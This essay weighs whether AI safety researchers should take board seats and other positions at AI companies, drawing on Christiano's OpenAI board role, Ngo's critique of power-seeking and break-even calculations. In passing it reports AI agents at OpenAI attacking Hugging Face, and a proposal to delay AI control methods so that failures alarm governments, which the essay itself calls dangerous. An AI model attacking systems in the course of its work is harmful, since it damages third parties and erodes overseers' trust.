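Christiano thinks a few companies may soon face very important choices. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he notes that OpenAI predicts it might fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own forecast is several months to several years. If automated researchers then speed up their own improvement, he thinks six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

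A good choice by one company may not be enough. Christiano believes that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination, so a government may make the decisive choice. But he argues that a leading company can still make coordination easier by slowing down, publishing evidence about risk and working toward shared standards. This argument is stronger now than it was in 2017, when nobody could be sure which organizations would lead.

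Positions often end before the important decision comes. Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board lasted about four years and ended two years before the board dismissed Altman. Christiano was one of Anthropic's first trustees but soon left for a government job. If a holder has a 15% chance of losing a position each year, the chance of still having it is 72% after two years, 52% after four and 38% after six. Anyone who expects decisive events within two years therefore has less reason to worry about losing the position too early.

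A company can also keep someone in a position but make the decisions elsewhere. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the board of the company itself. His committee's authority is better protected, since OpenAI has promised to notify California's attorney general before making any material change to it. But one reader of Christiano's statement pointed out that most of the danger comes from training a model and using it inside the company, both of which happen before there is a release to stop.

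Influence is no use if the holder's judgment gets worse. Richard Ngo, who has also worked at OpenAI, objected to the appointment and gave up his membership of Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley where Christiano's views are influential. He said that being affiliated with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave with less integrity. In *What just happened?* (2026), he gives the example of once voting down a forum post on the alignment community's failure to criticize AI companies, which he thinks he did because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

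Like Carlsmith before he joined Anthropic, Christiano published views that outsiders can compare with what he says later. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and asked people to judge OpenAI by behavior they can verify.

The premise that nobody as good would take the position is easy to apply selectively. A researcher at an AI company may believe that if they had not taken the job, a less careful person would be doing the safety work, but any competent engineer would have built the product. Both beliefs can be true, since careful people may be scarcer than competent engineers, but each needs its own evidence.

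Ngo argues that "someone else would do it" is especially misleading when the other party reasons the same way. He expects the team behind ChatGPT thought another company would release something similar. But at the other leading companies, the people most likely to do so were also researchers who said they were motivated by safety. Suppose three groups are each considering a step that does 90 units of harm if at least one of them takes it. If each expects the other two to go ahead, each counts its own harm as zero, and together they cause all 90. Ngo recommends choosing as if for everyone likely to reason similarly.

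Readers of an earlier post in the series, also called *What just happened?*, doubted that the past decade had gone worse than the alternatives. One asked how Ngo assessed what would have happened without any public alignment research. Another suggested that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, so any attempt to draw attention to powerful AI would have had a similar result. This second argument may excuse the field's overall record, but it doesn't justify a group's claim that its own contribution made no difference.

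Taking a position can require major sacrifices that aren't financial. Christiano remains an adviser to CAISI, the government's AI testing center, but the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. CAISI has therefore lost one of its best-known experts for its main work. He has also softened his public writing because he is a director. One reader defended this tradeoff, arguing that some thoughtful people should join powerful institutions and reason with them while others stay independent and speak freely. That division of labor works if enough good people stay outside, but nobody can ensure this when each person decides separately.

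### A break-even calculation

The first three premises can be turned into a rough calculation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the organization will make a decisive choice, a 50% chance that the position lasts until then, and a 10% chance that its holder improves the choice. The chance that all three happen is

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%.

The prize, meaning the value of the better choice, must therefore be worth more than 100 times all the costs. If the only cost were a grant of $30 million, the prize would have to be worth more than $3 billion. Each row below after the first changes one assumption:

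| Assumption | Net chance of a better choice | Prize needed, as a multiple of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 100 |
| The organization has a 40% chance of being decisive | 2% | 50 |
| The position is certain to last | 2% | 50 |
| The holder improves the choice 30% of the time | 3% | 33 |
| The holder improves the choice 1% of the time | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| The next candidate would have improved it 7% of the time | 0.3% | 333 |
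| The holder changes the choice 10% of the time, but a quarter of the changes do equal harm | 0.5% | 200 |

Because the chances multiply, doubling any one of them doubles their product. The least certain estimate therefore matters most, and that is usually the estimate of the holder's influence. A funder can look up how long directors tend to stay and which companies have the best models. But there are hardly any cases from which to estimate how often a single director changes a major decision, so one reasonable person might say 1% and another 30%.

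If the chance of being decisive is between 10% and 40%, and the chance of lasting is between 25% and 75%, the prize must be 4,000 times the costs to justify the investment at the pessimistic ends of all three ranges, but only 11 times the costs at the optimistic ends.

People can easily skew such numbers without lying. Raising each of the three starting estimates by half gives 30%, 75% and 15%. None of these looks unreasonable, but together they cut the required multiple from 100 to about 30. Ngo explains that the future could go so many ways that people can focus on the scenarios that suit them. He compares such arguments to those of an investor who believes the market is in a bubble but promises to sell before it bursts.

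One of Ngo's examples is Sam Altman, who argued around 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would make AI safer by leaving less unused computing power for a sudden jump later. Ngo stopped believing this was Altman's real reason when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add computing power.

Social pressure can also push people toward power when a comparison of their options favors something else. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* recounts its author's decision to leave a job and start a charity that looked like the best option in every comparison on paper. The author still felt constant, subtle signals from the effective altruism community that it was a mistake to turn down better-paid jobs and not to move to where influence was greatest.

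The size of the prize is the easiest number to distort. Suppose that preventing a catastrophe is worth $100 trillion and that a better choice would cut its probability by one percentage point. The prize is then $1 trillion, over 33,000 times a $30 million grant, so a 0.003% chance of winning it would justify the grant. Almost any research grant or position at an AI company would pass this test.

Comparing the position with the best alternative is more useful. A research grant of the same size might have a 10% chance of finding a good method, a 20% chance that a company then adopts it, and a benefit one tenth as large as the prize. That grant is worth 0.2% of the prize, while the position in the starting case is worth 1%. If the next candidate would have improved the choice 7% of the time, the position is worth only 0.3%, and the two are nearly equal.

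Acceleration can reverse the result because the loss it causes grows with the value of the prize. If buying the position speeds up AI enough to lose 0.2% of the prize, the value of the position with the strong second candidate falls to 0.1% of the prize, and the research grant is better. If the loss is 1%, even the position in the starting case is worth nothing before subtracting the money spent on it, however highly the prize is valued.

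### Ngo's case against seeking power

Even an honest calculation can leave out how other people will react to a bid for power. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples were raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, shaping the values of AI systems, favoring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants, keeping research secret, and recruiting students.

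Ngo gave two reasons for this pattern besides the community's sense of urgency. Many people in AI safety judge actions by their consequences, and power is an obvious way to bring about almost any large consequence. The community has also focused on an elite with similar motives. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* likewise suggests that the field may not achieve its goals without a broader base.

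Ngo's second claim was that people who gather power meet resistance. His examples were public criticism of AI developers for withholding their models, attacks on billionaire philanthropy, journalism that treated AI safety as a conspiracy, disputes about whose values AI would follow, and the accelerationist movement, which wants faster technological progress and defends models that anyone can download. He thought that damage to AI safety groups' reputation accumulates and that an "us versus them" attitude makes it harder to find the truth, though he did not think these groups should put avoiding criticism above everything else.

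His third claim was that the results of seeking power would vary more as AI became more important. An early investment in influence could become far more valuable, but it would also attract stronger rivals. The break-even calculation would therefore include a larger prize and a lower chance of keeping the position.

Ngo recommended work that informs the public or keeps power from becoming too concentrated, because outsiders are less likely to see it as a bid for control. He also thought decision-makers' competence would matter more than whether they already worried about AI, since competent people would take the risks seriously once the evidence was clearer. He warned against feeling responsible for making everything go well. Someone with that attitude will want to control anyone who might spoil the plan, and will want still more control when people resist.

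Ngo (2025), in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, added that power becomes more dangerous as a movement grows. He divided the history of AI safety and effective altruism into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, people worked out the main ideas. In the second, they built organizations. By the third, the movement was affecting national and international events. In the second wave, it made sense to accept many failures for the sake of a few huge successes, as Open Philanthropy did with its OpenAI grant. Ngo thinks this no longer works, because the largest effects may now be harmful.

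A project that costs 5 and has a 10% chance of gaining 100 is worth 5 on average. If it also has a 10% chance of doing 100 worth of harm, it is worth −5. A failed startup usually loses only its investors' money, but a bad AI law could make everyone worse off.

Ngo used environmentalism as a warning. He blamed it for blocking nuclear power and for laws that now slow clean energy, though he credited it with helping solar power. He told his audience to discount these claims by about a fifth. He thought AI safety could do similar damage if badly designed rules kept companies from using safety methods, or if centralizing power over AI made a takeover easier. He wanted people of good character in politics, where there are few clear lines that someone can be caught crossing.

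### Replies to Ngo

Several readers objected that Ngo's term covers ordinary advocacy. One imagined Alice, who goes to a networking event hoping to get a job in housing policy, and thought it absurd to call this power-seeking. Ngo agreed about a single event but said it would be different if Alice took every opportunity to pitch herself to the most powerful people she could find. Another reader doubted that AI safety groups seek more power than the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society. Ngo had claimed only that they seek more than most advocacy groups, but he hadn't measured it, and nobody in the discussion offered data.

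Others pointed out that Ngo's employer, OpenAI, was seeking far more power than any safety group and would benefit if safety groups had less. Ngo added a disclaimer and said he had left companies out because people already know they seek power. His claim about the world's defenses against power-seeking applies to companies too, and may help explain why the AI industry's money seemed to backfire in South Carolina's Senate race. So if an AI safety group declines to compete for a position, the industry won't necessarily get it, because other people may resist the industry.

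A later reviewer of Ngo's essay argued that polarization was unavoidable, because any issue that becomes prominent in American politics will divide the parties unless the electoral system changes. If so, AI safety groups face a tradeoff, since the public attention needed to pass laws also brings polarization. This weakens Ngo's advice but doesn't refute his description, which the reviewer accepted. But polarization was far from complete in 2026, when a Republican and a Democrat wrote the Great American AI Act together, so safety groups may still be able to affect how far it goes.

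One defender of the safety groups argued that the industry already opposed regulation because companies don't like paying for safety, and that the groups' search for influence had only activated this existing opposition. As evidence that the attacks were opportunistic, the defender said that money from Joe Lonsdale, a cofounder of the data company Palantir, had helped pay for ads accusing Alex Bores of being too close to Palantir.

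Ngo thinks provocation did matter in one case. He believes safety advocates' opposition to open models helped turn the accelerationists from anonymous social media accounts into an organized political force. Some carried flags daring the government to take their computer chips. A critic replied that the two sides would have clashed anyway as soon as anyone proposed a law that slowed AI down. The critic seems right that safety groups could have avoided the conflict only if they had made no significant demands, but they may have affected how early their opponents organized and how many allies those opponents found.

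*Pragmatisation the way forward*, a 2026 reply to Ngo, argues that the field should work with money and power instead of withdrawing from them. It proposes dividing AI safety into intellectual, political and capital arms, with the intellectual arm in authority over the other two. It notes that even a flawed regulator has more influence than an unobjectionable blog post. But giving researchers real authority over colleagues who control the money and the political contacts would be difficult. In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had legal authority over the company but still lost a power struggle with the people it depended on.

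### Sympathetic people or competent ones

A stronger reply to Ngo is that only sympathetic people in power will be enough. One reader expected little help from generally competent officials or a more respected safety movement. This reader wanted power to go to people with a rare combination of qualities, but with limits on its use from the start, and was suspicious of requests for power now that came with a promise to explain later how to use it.

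Ngo answered that people who expect disaster tend to overrate strategies for gaining power. The reader replied that the conclusion depended on why disaster seemed likely, not how likely it was. A competent official with ordinary views may not make an unusual decision that most sensible people would reject, such as stopping a very profitable project on uncertain evidence, even if preventing a disaster depends on it.

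The White House's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model partly supported each of them. Officials responded to clearer evidence, as Ngo had predicted, but they had to improvise. People who already understood the problem might have acted sooner and made better plans. They might not have needed to be in charge, because a competent official can use a good plan that someone else has already published.

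### How companies and governments adjust

A 2026 proposal is to judge safety work by how companies and governments adjust to it. Companies pay for some safety research because accidents hurt their brands and lead to lawsuits and regulation. In the proposal's simplified model, they keep paying until another dollar spent on safety brings them the same commercial benefit as one spent on capabilities. A company can therefore buy less safety research if outsiders supply some of what it wants. For example, a company might plan to spend 100 on safety, receive work worth 20 from a nonprofit, and cut its own spending by 18. Total safety work rises by only 2, and the company has 18 more to spend on larger models.

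Alarming incidents also make the public demand more safety, which reduces incidents and, in turn, public concern. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, for instance, gave companies stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security. On this view, a project that prevents small incidents may remove the pressure that would have prevented a large one. The proposal therefore favors work that companies have little reason to fund, such as ambitious alignment research, campaigns for laws, and ways to check whether countries are complying with a treaty.

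The proposal admits that these adjustments are slow and uneven, and that the thermostat stops working once AI systems can take over. It still suggests that companies should perhaps delay using some AI control methods so that visible failures can alarm governments first. This conclusion is dangerous because nobody knows when the last harmless failure will happen. An AI safety group that held back a safeguard would also lose much of its trust if people found out.

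The proposal is more useful for comparing positions. A director who persuades a company to buy a safeguard it would have bought after its next incident only brings the purchase forward by a few months. Getting the company to publish weaknesses in its own monitoring achieves more, because it had little commercial reason to do so. According to the proposal, political campaigns also provoke a response, since companies will spend more on lobbying, but they will probably still be worthwhile because the public distrusts technology companies and a later incident could make officials listen to groups that already have a plan.

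### A neutral expert and an unused method

Suppose an AI company will give a board seat to either an AI safety group's nominee or a retired aviation regulator with no strong views on AI. Over two years, the board will decide whether to release ten models, of which six are clearly safe, two are clearly dangerous and two are doubtful. The regulator would argue for delaying only the two dangerous models, while the nominee would also argue for delaying the doubtful ones.

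Whoever gets the seat also has to persuade the other directors. Say the regulator succeeds 50% of the time, because colleagues trust a director who isn't promoting a cause, and the nominee succeeds 30% of the time. On average, the regulator then delays one dangerous model, while the nominee delays 0.6 dangerous models and 0.6 doubtful ones. If delaying a doubtful model is worth a third as much as delaying a dangerous one, the nominee's total is equivalent to 0.8 dangerous models, so the regulator is the better director. If the nominee were as persuasive as the regulator, that total would be about 1.3.

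Even then, the nominee would add only 0.3 to what the regulator would have done. The safety group would probably do better to publish good tests or pay for staff the regulator could consult. Both would remain useful whoever got the seat. But the company chooses the neutral expert, and may prefer one who rarely objects. The group should find out who the other candidate is before it gives up the seat.

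The earlier example of a safety engineer showed how an insider can make a company more likely to use a published method. In a more extreme hypothetical case, no company would adopt a method without an insider. Developing the method cost 3, and placing the insider costs 2. With both, there is a 30% chance that a company adopts the method, which would be worth 100. Either alone is worth nothing, but together they have an expected value of 30, or 25 after subtracting both costs.

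The insider here is a good investment even if no rare decisive moment comes. The position doesn't have to last, because the method can stay in use after the insider leaves. The adjustment problem is small, because the company was not going to pay for the method. But the funder should first check whether an existing employee could do the job for less. If the insider will spend most of the week making models more capable, the funder should also subtract the harm of that work from the expected benefit.

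### Terms both sides could accept

Ngo opposes gaining power under false pretenses or without the integrity to use it well, but he doesn't object to all positions of power. The reader who wanted sympathetic people in power also wanted limits on them, so both could accept some positions on the right terms.

One such term is a set of published exit criteria. Ngo wants people to state the beliefs a decision depends on, and later to admit when those beliefs prove false or explain why they no longer matter. A new director could promise to resign if the company releases a model despite an order to stop, or withholds test results for six months. Outsiders can also easily verify a resignation. An employee who stays and quietly refuses some of the work may be just as principled, but outsiders can't see that refusal.

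Christiano's statement gave estimates of risk but no conditions for resigning. One reader who considers technical work at OpenAI unethical still found his board role defensible, because they trusted him to leave and explain why if necessary. They had second thoughts after learning that in 2021 Christiano had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which restricted criticism of the company, and had never mentioned it publicly. Christiano then gave a detailed explanation, which the reader found reasonable, and said he owned no OpenAI shares. Written criteria for resigning would have let his supporters rely less on their impression of his character.

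Funders could also publish reviews on a fixed date. They would write down their estimates beforehand, including who else might have held the position, and ask someone outside the organization to compare those estimates with what happened. Open Philanthropy's review questions from 2017 were a good start, but dated estimates are much harder to reinterpret afterwards.

Rules can also be bent. Some of Ngo's readers noted that people who value integrity often disagree about what it requires, so anyone can pick a convenient version. Another replied that a group's settled rules are harder to change than a forecast, because forecasts are supposed to change with the evidence.

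The terms could also require the holder to use the position to produce public goods. Suppose obtaining a seat takes resources worth 10, and its holder persuades the company to publish a yearly report on its safety failures that is worth 3 to everyone else. After four years the reports are worth 12 in total, which is more than the seat took to obtain, even if no decisive choice ever comes. Outsiders also have less reason to resist someone who uses their influence to provide useful information. As with outside evaluators, the terms should settle in advance what the holder can publish.

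Funders could give people credit for turning down power. A researcher who replied to Ngo recalled that in early 2023 their group discussed several ways of making language models more capable, including giving them space to write notes while thinking. The group published none of them and continued its theoretical work, but later had trouble keeping staff and raising money. The researcher thought its members might have become richer and more famous if they had pursued the ideas. Funders could ask applicants which positions or results they have given up, and accept a dated private record as evidence.
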